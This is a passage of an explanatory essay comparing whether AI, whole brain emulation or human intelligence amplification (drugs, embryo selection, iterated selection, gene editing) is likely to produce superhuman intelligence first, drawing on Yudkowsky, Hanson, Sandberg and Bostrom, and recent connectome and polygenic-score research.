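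Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI before amplification are mostly practical. He argued that drugs such as caffeine will not make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein, that regulators may refuse to approve experiments on people, and that even geniuses take years to learn their field. He was not strongly confident that safe AI is easier than amplification, and said he might change jobs if someone found an amplification technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

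Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, has since reached a similar view on timing. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023), he doubts that the available kinds of human enhancement will contribute much before AI reaches human-level generality. After that, he thinks they could keep people level with AI for a few weeks or months at most. He expects advanced AI to develop whole brain emulation quickly, in which case AI would be upgrading the human mind.

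Yudkowsky still supports enhancing human intelligence. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, recommends it because smarter people might find a way out of the danger from AI, but says they could never compete with a superintelligence.

### Hanson's case for emulation first

The economist Robin Hanson thought that emulation was more likely than hand-built AI to succeed first. He and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. In Hanson's view, a mind's power comes mostly from a vast stock of knowledge and many modest, specialized insights, with only a few big ideas among them. AI researchers have to find these insights slowly, a few at a time, while emulation would capture the whole stock at once by copying a brain. Emulation requires faster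 computers, better scanners and accurate models of brain cells, and engineers can work on all of these without a theory of intelligence.

Hanson later asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialties had advanced toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Typical answers, reported in *The Age of Em* (2016), were between 5 and 10 per cent of the distance. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries, which would leave emulation plenty of time to arrive first.

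Yudkowsky replied that a few deep insights may matter more than many small ones. Human brains closely resemble chimpanzee brains in their basic design, yet only humans developed science and technology. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, he also notes that human ancestors became sharply more effective even though natural selection had acted on their genes at a roughly steady rate. He expected an AI to take over the search for insights at some point, after which the pace of human discovery would be a poor guide to further progress.

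That last reply leaves open which route comes first, because people have to find the insights themselves until an AI is good enough to do research, and emulation could arrive during that time. The answer depends on how many insights people must supply before an AI can help find the rest. Hanson's slow rate is compatible with an early AI if a few dozen are enough, but emulation has a good chance if an AI needs nearly all of them. Hanson described their disagreement about which approach would succeed first as modest. They differed much more over whether a single AI project could suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful.

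Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, thought emulation was a more predictable route than AI. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), they reasoned that emulation may be largely an engineering problem because it depends mostly on scaling up existing technologies, such as microscopy and large simulations of brain tissue. They thought AI might need new discoveries, whose timing can't be predicted.

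A predictable technology may arrive later than an unpredictable one. Suppose emulation is certain to arrive in 2060, while AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2020 and 2120. On average, AI arrives ten years after emulation, but it still has a 40 per cent chance of arriving first. Uncertainty about AI was therefore a reason to doubt any confident prediction of which would come first, including a prediction that emulation would.

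### What evolution shows

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI cannot be too difficult because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and in far less time. Chalmers gives a version of this argument. If the argument works, it supports the case for AI more than the case for emulation, because it suggests that a search process can find an intelligent system even when nobody understands intelligence.

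The search might be extremely long. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that repeating a billion years of the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest conventional supercomputers manage about 10¹⁸. Engineers could avoid much of the waste, since evolution often favored traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease, but nobody knows how much less computation they would need.

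How hard something was to evolve may also be a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Animals never evolved anything like a propeller shaft, which engineers find simple, and engineers still struggle to build machines that heal as animals do. Yudkowsky discusses how the two kinds of difficulty are related as a separate problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Shulman and Bostrom raised a more basic objection in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion, everyone who wonders how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Its evolution on Earth therefore does not show that it was easy, just as talking only to lottery winners would not show that lotteries are easy to win.

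This objection applies less to evidence from other animals. Octopuses and crows can solve fairly complicated problems, and their ancestors separated from those of humans long before any of these lineages became clever. People would still be here to ask the question if octopuses were stupid, so the repeated appearance of such abilities suggests that evolution reaches that level without extraordinary luck. It provides little evidence about how hard it was to get from there to language and science, a step only the human lineage took.

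The strength of the objection depends on what people may infer from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. There would be more observers if intelligent life evolved easily, so anyone who accepts this assumption can reject the objection altogether. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as though you were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist. Shulman and Bostrom think that evidence from other species and from the timing of evolution can then answer the objection only in part.

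The evolutionary argument shows at most that engineers could create intelligence through a search they do not fully understand. This alone doesn't put AI ahead of emulation. Large neural networks have since provided a much more direct test of whether such a search can create intelligence.

### What large trained networks show

Developers built today's leading AI systems by a method that neither side in the 2008 debate had favored. They start with a large network whose parameters have random values and train it on an enormous amount of text and other data. A fairly simple procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the network's predictions. The network develops many abilities, such as translating text or repairing a program, though nobody wrote rules for them.

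The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* draws a different lesson from flight than Yudkowsky did. It argues that the brain's complexity and mystery are poor reasons to think AI is far away. One of its imaginary speakers suggests that the main variables are the size of a network and how long it trains. By the speaker's estimate, the largest network at the time was about a thousandth the size of a human brain, but networks were growing quickly. On this view, engineers can build an AI without fully understanding the brain, just as they can build a plane without fully understanding birds.

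The results so far favor Yudkowsky's conclusion. AI systems already do a substantial part of the work of building their successors, while nobody has emulated a human brain, much less upgraded one. But the way this happened weakens some of his reasoning. He argued that engineers could not build a flying machine while flight remained mysterious to them, and he wanted intelligence to stop being "any kind of mystery whatever" before people built it. Developers have built machines that write software and solve difficult mathematical problems, but they know rather little about how the machines do it.

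Elsewhere in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky makes an observation that fits events better. He notes that more computing power reduces how much theory people need to develop AI. If simulating a brain takes more computing power than the brain embodies, then computers may be powerful enough for people to build an AI with little theory long before they can run a faithful emulation. This shorter argument needs no assumptions about sanity or the progress of neuroscience, and it applies to unmodified emulations as well as upgraded ones.

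The argument assumes that training is affordable, so the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running one matters. It also assumes that an AI can match a brain without using much more computing power than the brain does. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* rejects Yudkowsky's expectation that a self-improving AI could far surpass the brain's computing efficiency. If the brain is already very efficient, AI has a smaller advantage over emulation, though it still avoids the extra computation needed to simulate biology.

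Hanson was right that a mind needs a great deal of content. Language models get much of theirs from text that people wrote, which records much of what people know. This gives developers some of the benefit he expected from emulation without scanning anyone's brain. His estimate of the pace of AI progress now looks too slow, because a general training method let many specialties advance together without waiting for separate insights in each.

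The new method also changed the contrast that Muehlhauser and Salamon drew between AI and emulation. Emulation had seemed predictable mainly because it could advance by scaling up existing technology. Once researchers found that larger networks trained on more data usually perform better, they could improve AI partly by scaling too. They still cannot predict exactly which abilities a given increase in scale will bring, or whether scaling alone will produce a system that can choose good research questions.

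Engineers might also be able to upgrade an emulated brain without the detailed theory of the brain that Yudkowsky thought they would need. An emulated brain is a network on a computer, so they could try to train it further, much as they train artificial networks, and keep the versions that do better. Biological circuits may respond badly to such training, and the danger to the mind's sanity would remain. But if the success of trained networks is evidence that AI can be built without a theory of intelligence, it also suggests that an emulation might be upgraded without one.

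In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky objected that users of neural networks cannot see how the networks reach their decisions. He feared that researchers would perfect techniques powerful enough to produce AI but unable to give it reliably safe goals, and that replacing those techniques might mean redoing decades of work. Training has put AI ahead of emulation partly because developers can improve a network without first understanding how it reaches its decisions.

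## Whole brain emulation: what it requires and how far it has got

The case for emulation rests on the hope that technicians can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what this would take in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop the year before. They argue that engineers need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Researchers still have to understand enough to know which data to collect and how to tell whether a copy is working.

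Sandberg and Bostrom grade success on a scale that runs from a list of the brain's parts to a copy that is the same person as the original. To speed up work on emulation, a copy would have to do a skilled job such as a neuroscientist's, even if it was not conscious and did not count as the same person. A copy with only a generic human ability to learn would need years of schooling first, so the most useful copy would keep the memories and skills of the person it came from.

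### Scanning, translation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three tasks, one of which is scanning. The usual plan is to slice a dead brain into sections a few tens of nanometers thick (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter) and image each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers across or less, and the workshop's participants thought a scan would have to resolve details of about 5 nanometers within each section. Electron microscopes could do that in 2008, but it is hard to do for a whole human brain with very little damage to the tissue.

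Translation turns the images into a working model. Software has to line up the sections, correct distortions, follow each neuron from one section to the next and find the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It then has to estimate how each cell and synapse behaves, including how strongly each synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The images mostly show shapes, and nobody yet knows how much of a neuron's behavior researchers can infer from its shape.

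Simulation means running the model on a computer with enough memory and speed, along with a simulated body and surroundings for it to respond to. The body and surroundings are comparatively easy. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that convincing versions of both would take several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what they thought a fairly simple model of the brain would need.

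The three tasks attract very different amounts of money. Computers improve because of a mass market unrelated to emulation, while microscopes and tracing software depend mostly on research budgets. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and reading a neuron's function off an image, have almost no other use, and Sandberg and Bostrom considered progress on these the hardest to forecast. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighboring fields.

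### How much detail an emulation needs

A model of the brain could track anything from the average activity of large groups of neurons to the position of every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala had proposed at the workshop. They estimated what it would take to run a human brain in real time at eight of them:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
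|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
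| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

These are order-of-magnitude guesses. For level 4, the inputs that Sandberg and Bostrom list actually multiply out to 10¹⁹ operations a second. But the range matters more than the exact figures. Today's fastest supercomputers are fast enough, or nearly fast enough, for level 4, but 10,000 times too slow for level 5 and 10²⁵ times too slow for level 10.

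A coarser model of the brain needs less computing power but more understanding. The mechanics of molecules are well understood, so a model at that level would need few new ideas, but it would need an impossible amount of data and computing power. To replace the molecules in a synapse with a simple formula, researchers have to know which formula gives the right result.

Such a formula exists only if the fine detail averages out, a condition called scale separation. An engineer can predict what a computer program will do from its bits alone, without tracking the electric currents in the chips. In turbulent water, however, small eddies keep altering the large ones, so a model that leaves them out goes wrong. Emulation needs only the detail down to some cutoff if brains resemble computers in this respect, but Sandberg and Bostrom accept that it is infeasible if brains resemble turbulence all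 the way down. Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision in an experiment, which is some reason for worry. But an emulation only has to behave as the original plausibly might have, not predict everything the brain will do, and real brains work despite a good deal of random noise.

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to model molecules and is therefore infeasible. No experiment has settled the matter. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list as a central open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

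Their own estimates show how much the computing requirement depends on the level of detail. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million operations a second, using models that treat the neuron as a single point or divide it into five compartments. At that rate, a human brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need at most 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which a present-day supercomputer could supply. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5 is 25,000 times higher, largely because they allowed 10,000 compartments per neuron. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to what an emulation requires.

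Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and the connections between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. For the simpler models, raw speed is no longer the main obstacle. A simulated mouse brain would need one or two terabytes of memory, while a leading AI chip has 288 gigabytes, so engineers would have to spread the brain over several chips that constantly exchange signals. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of such chips, but the neurons were highly simplified and the wiring did not come from a scan of anyone's brain.

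### What the worm shows

Scanning and simulation are no longer serious obstacles to emulating the roundworm *C. elegans*. An ordinary home computer can simulate its 300 or so neurons. The biologist John White and his colleagues spent fifteen years on the 1986 map of its wiring, tracing neurons by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Other teams have since mapped about ten more worms. Yet no one has emulated the worm, which suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough.

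Nobody has yet fully emulated even a worm's nervous system. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl. Signals pass from its nervous system to its body but not back, and it can't yet follow a smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. In BAAIWorm, which a different group introduced in 2024, signals pass in both directions. It has 136 detailed neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves toward an attractive chemical in the same zigzag way as a real worm. However, the programmers had direct electrical recordings for only five representative neurons and assigned values to the others by type. They also used software to adjust the properties of the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings from real worms.

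Such tuning can produce the right behavior for the wrong reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation, and reserve "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate her style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. A worm model tuned to one kind of crawling may fail similarly in a new situation.

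Another approach ignores the wiring and learns from recorded activity alone. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about twenty seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This is a lot of data for an animal with 300 neurons, and the networks would still not predict behavior.

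### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Electron microscope images show little about the molecules in a synapse. Those molecules largely determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly. The size of a synapse roughly indicates its strength, but two synapses that look alike can work quite differently if they contain different receptors.

Neurons also communicate outside the wiring. They release neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can spread to cells the neuron doesn't touch and act for anything from seconds to hours. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides. Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the responses of others. The signals often did not go where the wiring diagram predicted, partly because of neuropeptides. According to Zanichelli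 and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides as of 2025.

A map also records only a single moment. A brain learns by strengthening, weakening, growing and removing connections, so an emulation with fixed connections could not remember an experiment it ran that morning. To work for long as a useful researcher, it would need the rules that govern these changes. Those rules are hard to observe with this kind of scan because slicing the brain kills the animal, so nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something.

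Differences between individuals make the gap harder to fill. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, so an average over many worms may not describe any actual worm. But these worms still behave much alike, which suggests that much of the detail may not matter, at least for behavior that all worms share. It could matter far more for a person's memories, which differ from person to person.

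Researchers could supply the missing values by recording how neurons behave in a living brain and adjusting the model to fit. But the most complete simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish, whose heads are transparent, and about half the neurons in the worm. Most of these recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at a time, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording in mammals out of reach for the foreseeable future. If so, researchers who want to emulate a human brain will have to learn how structure determines function in small animals and hope that the same rules hold in people.

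### What researchers have built from the fly's wiring

The fruit fly provides better evidence for emulation than the worm does. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium completed a wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, covering about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and correcting its errors took 33 person-years. Another team has since mapped the entire central nervous system of a male, which has about 166,000 neurons.

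Philip Shiu and his colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a model of about 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The map supplied the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, and predictions of each neuron's transmitter determined whether its synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Shiu's team fitted only one number, a strength shared by every synapse. They set it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube would fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

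They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to tastes or to a touch on the antennae, and which neurons a fly needs to feed or groom. Experiments on real flies confirmed 91 per cent of the 164 predictions. This is impressive for a model with a single fitted number, and it suggests that wiring and transmitter types alone determine much of what some circuits do. The account in Zanichelli and colleagues is not independent, since Shiu co-wrote the report, but the test itself compared the model with living animals.

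The model is a long way from a working fly brain. All its neurons are silent until the experimenter activates some of them, whereas a real brain is always active. It has no gap junctions, it treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited other neurons, and its synapses do not change with experience. The tests covered feeding and grooming, which had already been studied thoroughly and which all flies do in much the same way, so good results there do not show that the model would correctly reproduce a fly's memories or choices.

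Lappalainen and colleagues filled in missing values differently. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, kept the wiring fixed, and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the simulated cells then responded like their counterparts in real flies, although the training used no recordings from those cells. This method combines a scan with the kind of training that produces modern AI. It works when researchers know what a circuit is for, as they do with motion detection, and would be much harder to apply to the parts of a human brain that plan an experiment.

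Other teams have built detailed simulated fly bodies. One has 67 moving segments and can walk, fly and turn sharply, but it is controlled by an artificial neural network that was trained to imitate real flies and is not based on the fly's own wiring. Realistic movement on a screen is therefore poor evidence that anyone has "uploaded" a fly. A body attached to Shiu's brain model would qualify only if the wiring, rather than an added controller, produced the behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the much better test of training an animal before scanning it and seeing whether the emulation remembers. Shiu's experiments did not test for anything the scanned fly had learned.

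### From fly to mouse to human

The largest piece of mammal brain that researchers have mapped densely is a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. The researchers recorded activity in the living mouse before slicing the tissue, so they could compare what neurons did with how they were connected. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and software detected 523 million synapses in it, about ten times as many as in the fly. It is about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimeters, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. The largest comparable human sample is also about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

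Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, and that recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimeters of brain, so its map costs about $10 million, or $125 million per cubic millimeter. The table applies the zebrafish prices per neuron and per cubic millimeter to larger brains to give a rough idea of how much work remains. The data volumes assume images with a resolution of 10 nanometers in every direction. The number of human neurons is Sandberg and Bostrom's round figure, and all the other inputs come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

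| Brain | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Image data | Cost at $100 per neuron | Cost at $125 million per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 80 terabytes | $14 million | $5 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 440 | 1 million terabytes | $7 billion | $55 billion |
| Human | 100 billion | 1.2 million | 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes | $10 trillion | $150 trillion |

The two prices lead to different estimates because mammals have larger neurons. A fly brain takes about 0.6 gigabytes of images per neuron, a mouse brain about 14 and a human brain about 24. The higher estimates are probably closer for imaging and storage, which depend on volume. Neither column is a forecast, since nobody would start on a human brain at today's prices. To map one for $1 billion, researchers would need to cut the price to a cent per neuron, one ten-thousandth of the zebrafish price. The price has fallen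 about 165-fold since the worm map of 1986.

These sums cover only a single attempt at the wiring diagram, not the experiments needed to find out how the synapses work. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to emulate an invertebrate, a small mammal and a large mammal before a person, partly to check that skills and memories survive and partly for safety. By their standards, no one has yet emulated even an invertebrate.

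### How much of the remaining work is engineering

Optimists about emulation can reply, in line with Muehlhauser and Salamon, that much of this is a matter of scaling up existing technology. If the simpler models turn out to be good enough, the computing power for a human brain already exists. Mapping dead tissue has no fundamental limits like those on recording from a living brain. Technicians can take as long as they like and run many microscopes at once.

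AI has also made tracing much faster. A fly project in 2018 needed an average of 11.2 hours of human work to reconstruct each neuron, while FlyWire needed about 19 minutes, some 35 times less. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest tracing programs have reduced important kinds of error by a further factor of ten or more, so checking a map of mammal tissue now costs about as much as imaging it. AI-based compression can shrink the image files by up to 128 times, which would reduce the data for a human brain to around 20 million terabytes. But better tracing doesn't make imaging cheaper, so a much cheaper map also requires faster microscopes.

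Expansion microscopy could show some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss, because it preserves labels on particular proteins. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which moves tiny structures far enough apart for light microscopes to distinguish them. Researchers can also give each neuron a molecular barcode that helps software match its fragments across gaps. They have demonstrated these abilities separately, but Zanichelli and colleagues report no map of a whole mammal brain that combines them.

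The engineering case is convincing for scanning and fairly convincing for simulation. It is much weaker for translation, where researchers still don't know which details matter or how to infer function from structure. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that money speeds up translation differently from scanning and simulation. A sponsor can buy more microscopes and computers, but spending more on research is a much less reliable way to gain an understanding of neurons.

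A larval zebrafish may soon provide a better test. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and published the data as a benchmark for programs that predict brain activity. They are now mapping the wiring of the same fish, which will let them measure how much knowing the wiring improves the predictions. If it helps a lot, the problem of translation will look more manageable, and AI agents might make quick progress on it because the benchmark gives them a clear score.

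If emulation depends on AI to trace neurons, compress images and perhaps work out how synapses behave, as the optimists' reply implies, then fairly capable AI has to come first, but seed AI does not. A tracing program can't design its own successor, and better tracing programs could in principle help complete emulation while AI agents were still poor at choosing research questions. But AI already does much of the work of building better AI, while no one has yet fully emulated a worm. Emulation could still come first if AI research stalled for a long time, or if translation proved easy and someone funded a great many microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom listed being overtaken by AI among the risks to their project.

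## Intelligence amplification: how large the gains are and how long they take

Vinge considered amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI because it starts with a mind that already works. In his view, evolution had already solved the hardest development problems, whereas AI researchers would first have to figure out what people really are and then reproduce all of it in machines. He saw a possible precedent in the origin of life, which may have begun as an adjunct to the growth of crystals.

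Vinge also noticed that amplification doesn't need its own research program. Every improvement in how people find and share information adds a little to it, usually without the developers thinking of their work that way. Of the projects he listed, he thought the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was progressing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else.

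The case for amplification has weakened in part, because developers were able to train neural networks without first having to figure out what people are. Amplification still starts from a working mind, but that advantage matters little if the available improvements are small or take decades.

### Drugs, schooling and training

Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil make people more alert within hours. In trials on healthy adults, they have typically improved scores on tests of memory and attention by a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. An equivalent gain in IQ would be two or three points, and it would wear off with the drug. The effects of memory training last longer, but people mostly get better at the exercises they practice.

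Schooling has a larger effect, perhaps one to five IQ points for each extra year. Better nutrition also helps children who lack iodine or other essential nutrients. *SRG 4*, a later session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarizes his view that such measures can bring modest gains. But leading scientists are mostly well fed and have already spent twenty years in education, so better schools and diets would make more people able to do research without making the best researchers much cleverer.

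### How embryo selection works

A couple who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) usually have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA of each one from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of thousands of common genetic variants. Geneticists weight each variant by how strongly it goes with the trait in studies of hundreds of thousands of people. The couple then implant the embryo with the highest score. Their expected gain is the difference between that embryo's predicted IQ and the average for the batch:

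gain = 15 × r × m ÷ √2

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √2 appears because siblings have the same parents, so the variance of their scores is half that of the general population. The term m is how far the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

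Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men, which is a correlation of 0.207. A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, so the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is 15 × 0.207 × 1.16 ÷ 1.41, or about 2.5 IQ points. The team also simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found a similar gain of about 3 points from ten embryos.

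Extra embryos soon stop making much difference. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. Improving the genetic score used to choose among them helps more. A score that explains four times as much of the variance in intelligence also doubles the gain, and geneticists can improve scores by studying more people.

An individual child may differ greatly from the average. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents choosing from ten embryos using a better score, one that explained 15 per cent of the variance. They expected the chosen child to have an IQ of about 106, but with a 95 per cent range of 88 to 125 and roughly a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. Even that range depends on the assumption that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all the genetic influence. The team also examined scores for height, which are much more accurate than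 scores for IQ, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five.

### Estimates from 2014 to today

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) guessed that future scores would predict differences among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, so that selecting the best of ten would gain 11.5 points. Even so, they concluded that selection on its own would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years. The score that Karavani's team used five years later had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points among siblings, which strengthens that conclusion.

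Scores have improved since 2019. The developers of a recent commercial score report that it explains 16.4 per cent of the variance on a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. But parents choosing an embryo need a score that can tell siblings apart, and some of a score's accuracy comes from differences between families, such as ancestry or the home that educated parents provide. When the developers compared 4,642 pairs of siblings, the correlation between score and test result fell from 0.41 to 0.36. They argue that a test lasting a few minutes measures intelligence poorly, and that the score's correlation with intelligence itself is about 0.45.

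The developers have kept their algorithm secret, so nobody else can fully check that result. A score they built from public data showed a similar pattern, but other researchers found a much larger drop among siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* attributes about half of the predictive power of cognitive and educational scores to differences between families.

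Two estimates also put a limit on the gain from any score of this kind. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a large study of siblings, which implies that common variants can explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. The best of ten embryos would then gain about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which a person's result typically changes on a retest a month later. The writer Gwern Branwen is more optimistic in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimating that common variants explain at least 33 per cent and that the limit is about 9 points.

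The table applies the formula to each set of assumptions.

| Assumption | Standard deviation among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score used by Karavani and colleagues | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Commercial score, as tested | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Gusev's upper limit | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Commercial score, adjusted for test error | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Branwen's upper limit | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
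| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The adjusted commercial score appears to exceed Gusev's limit, but adjusting for test error would raise his limit too. A gain of about 5 points from a typical IVF cycle therefore seems realistic for couples of European descent, if the developers' results hold up. The gain would be smaller for other groups. In American children, the commercial score's effect was about a third weaker among African Americans and perhaps 40 per cent weaker among East Asian Americans.

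Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group that led the 2019 study, lists further reasons to expect less in practice. Older mothers produce fewer embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Selecting against a disease such as heart disease as well reduces the IQ gain, because the same embryo is rarely the best on both measures. Variants that raise IQ may also have unwanted effects, because there is some genetic overlap with anorexia and autism. The developers of the commercial score looked for a link with autistic traits and found none. Fertility clinics do not offer such screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

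A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. About 1.3 people in a thousand have an IQ above 145. If everyone's IQ rose by 6 points, about 4.7 in a thousand would, which is three and a half times as many. But if only 2 per cent of parents used selection, the number of such people would rise by about 5 per cent.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

A child from an embryo selected today would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and probably finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. A prodigy might do original research by about 2047. Parents and schools can speed up a gifted child's education by a few years, but a newborn would still need at least about two decades to become a scientist, however much money was spent.

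The delay applies to every method that works on embryos, however large its effect. It also slows the research, because nobody can confirm that a method raises adult intelligence until the first children are old enough to test. A participant in *SRG 4* thought that greatly enhanced people might be able to solve humanity's most dangerous problems, "assuming we last long enough for them to mature".

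### Repeated selection and gene editing

Iterated embryo selection would fit several generations of selection into the wait for one child. It has four steps:

1. Technicians choose the embryos with the best scores.
2. They take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. They combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. They repeat the process until large genetic changes have built up, and then implant an embryo.

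According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, Shulman first described the technique in this form in 2009. Iterated selection could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. Enlarging a single batch of embryos soon adds little, because an embryo can only inherit what its two parents carry and the best combinations are very rare. Each new round recombines the chosen embryos' genetic variants, creating new differences to select from. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that selecting one embryo in ten each round could add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten.

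Today's polygenic scores would give less. At 7.3 points a round, five rounds would add at most about 36 points, and probably fewer, because the variants in a score are often only markers that lie near the variants that affect intelligence. Each round separates some markers from those variants, which makes the score less accurate.

If a round took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years, which is short compared with the childhood that follows. The main obstacle is the second step. Researchers have made working eggs from stem cells in mice, but nobody is known to have had a child from eggs or sperm made this way. Cells also pick up mutations as they grow in a laboratory, and more would accumulate over several rounds.

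Gene editing would change the variants directly. The first edited babies were born in China in 2018, after a scientist altered a single gene to try to make them resistant to HIV. Raising intelligence would take many more changes. If 10,000 variants, all equally common and equally important, account for half the variance in IQ, each favorable copy would add about 0.15 points. A gain of 15 points would then take a hundred successful edits, with few harmful mistakes elsewhere in the genome.

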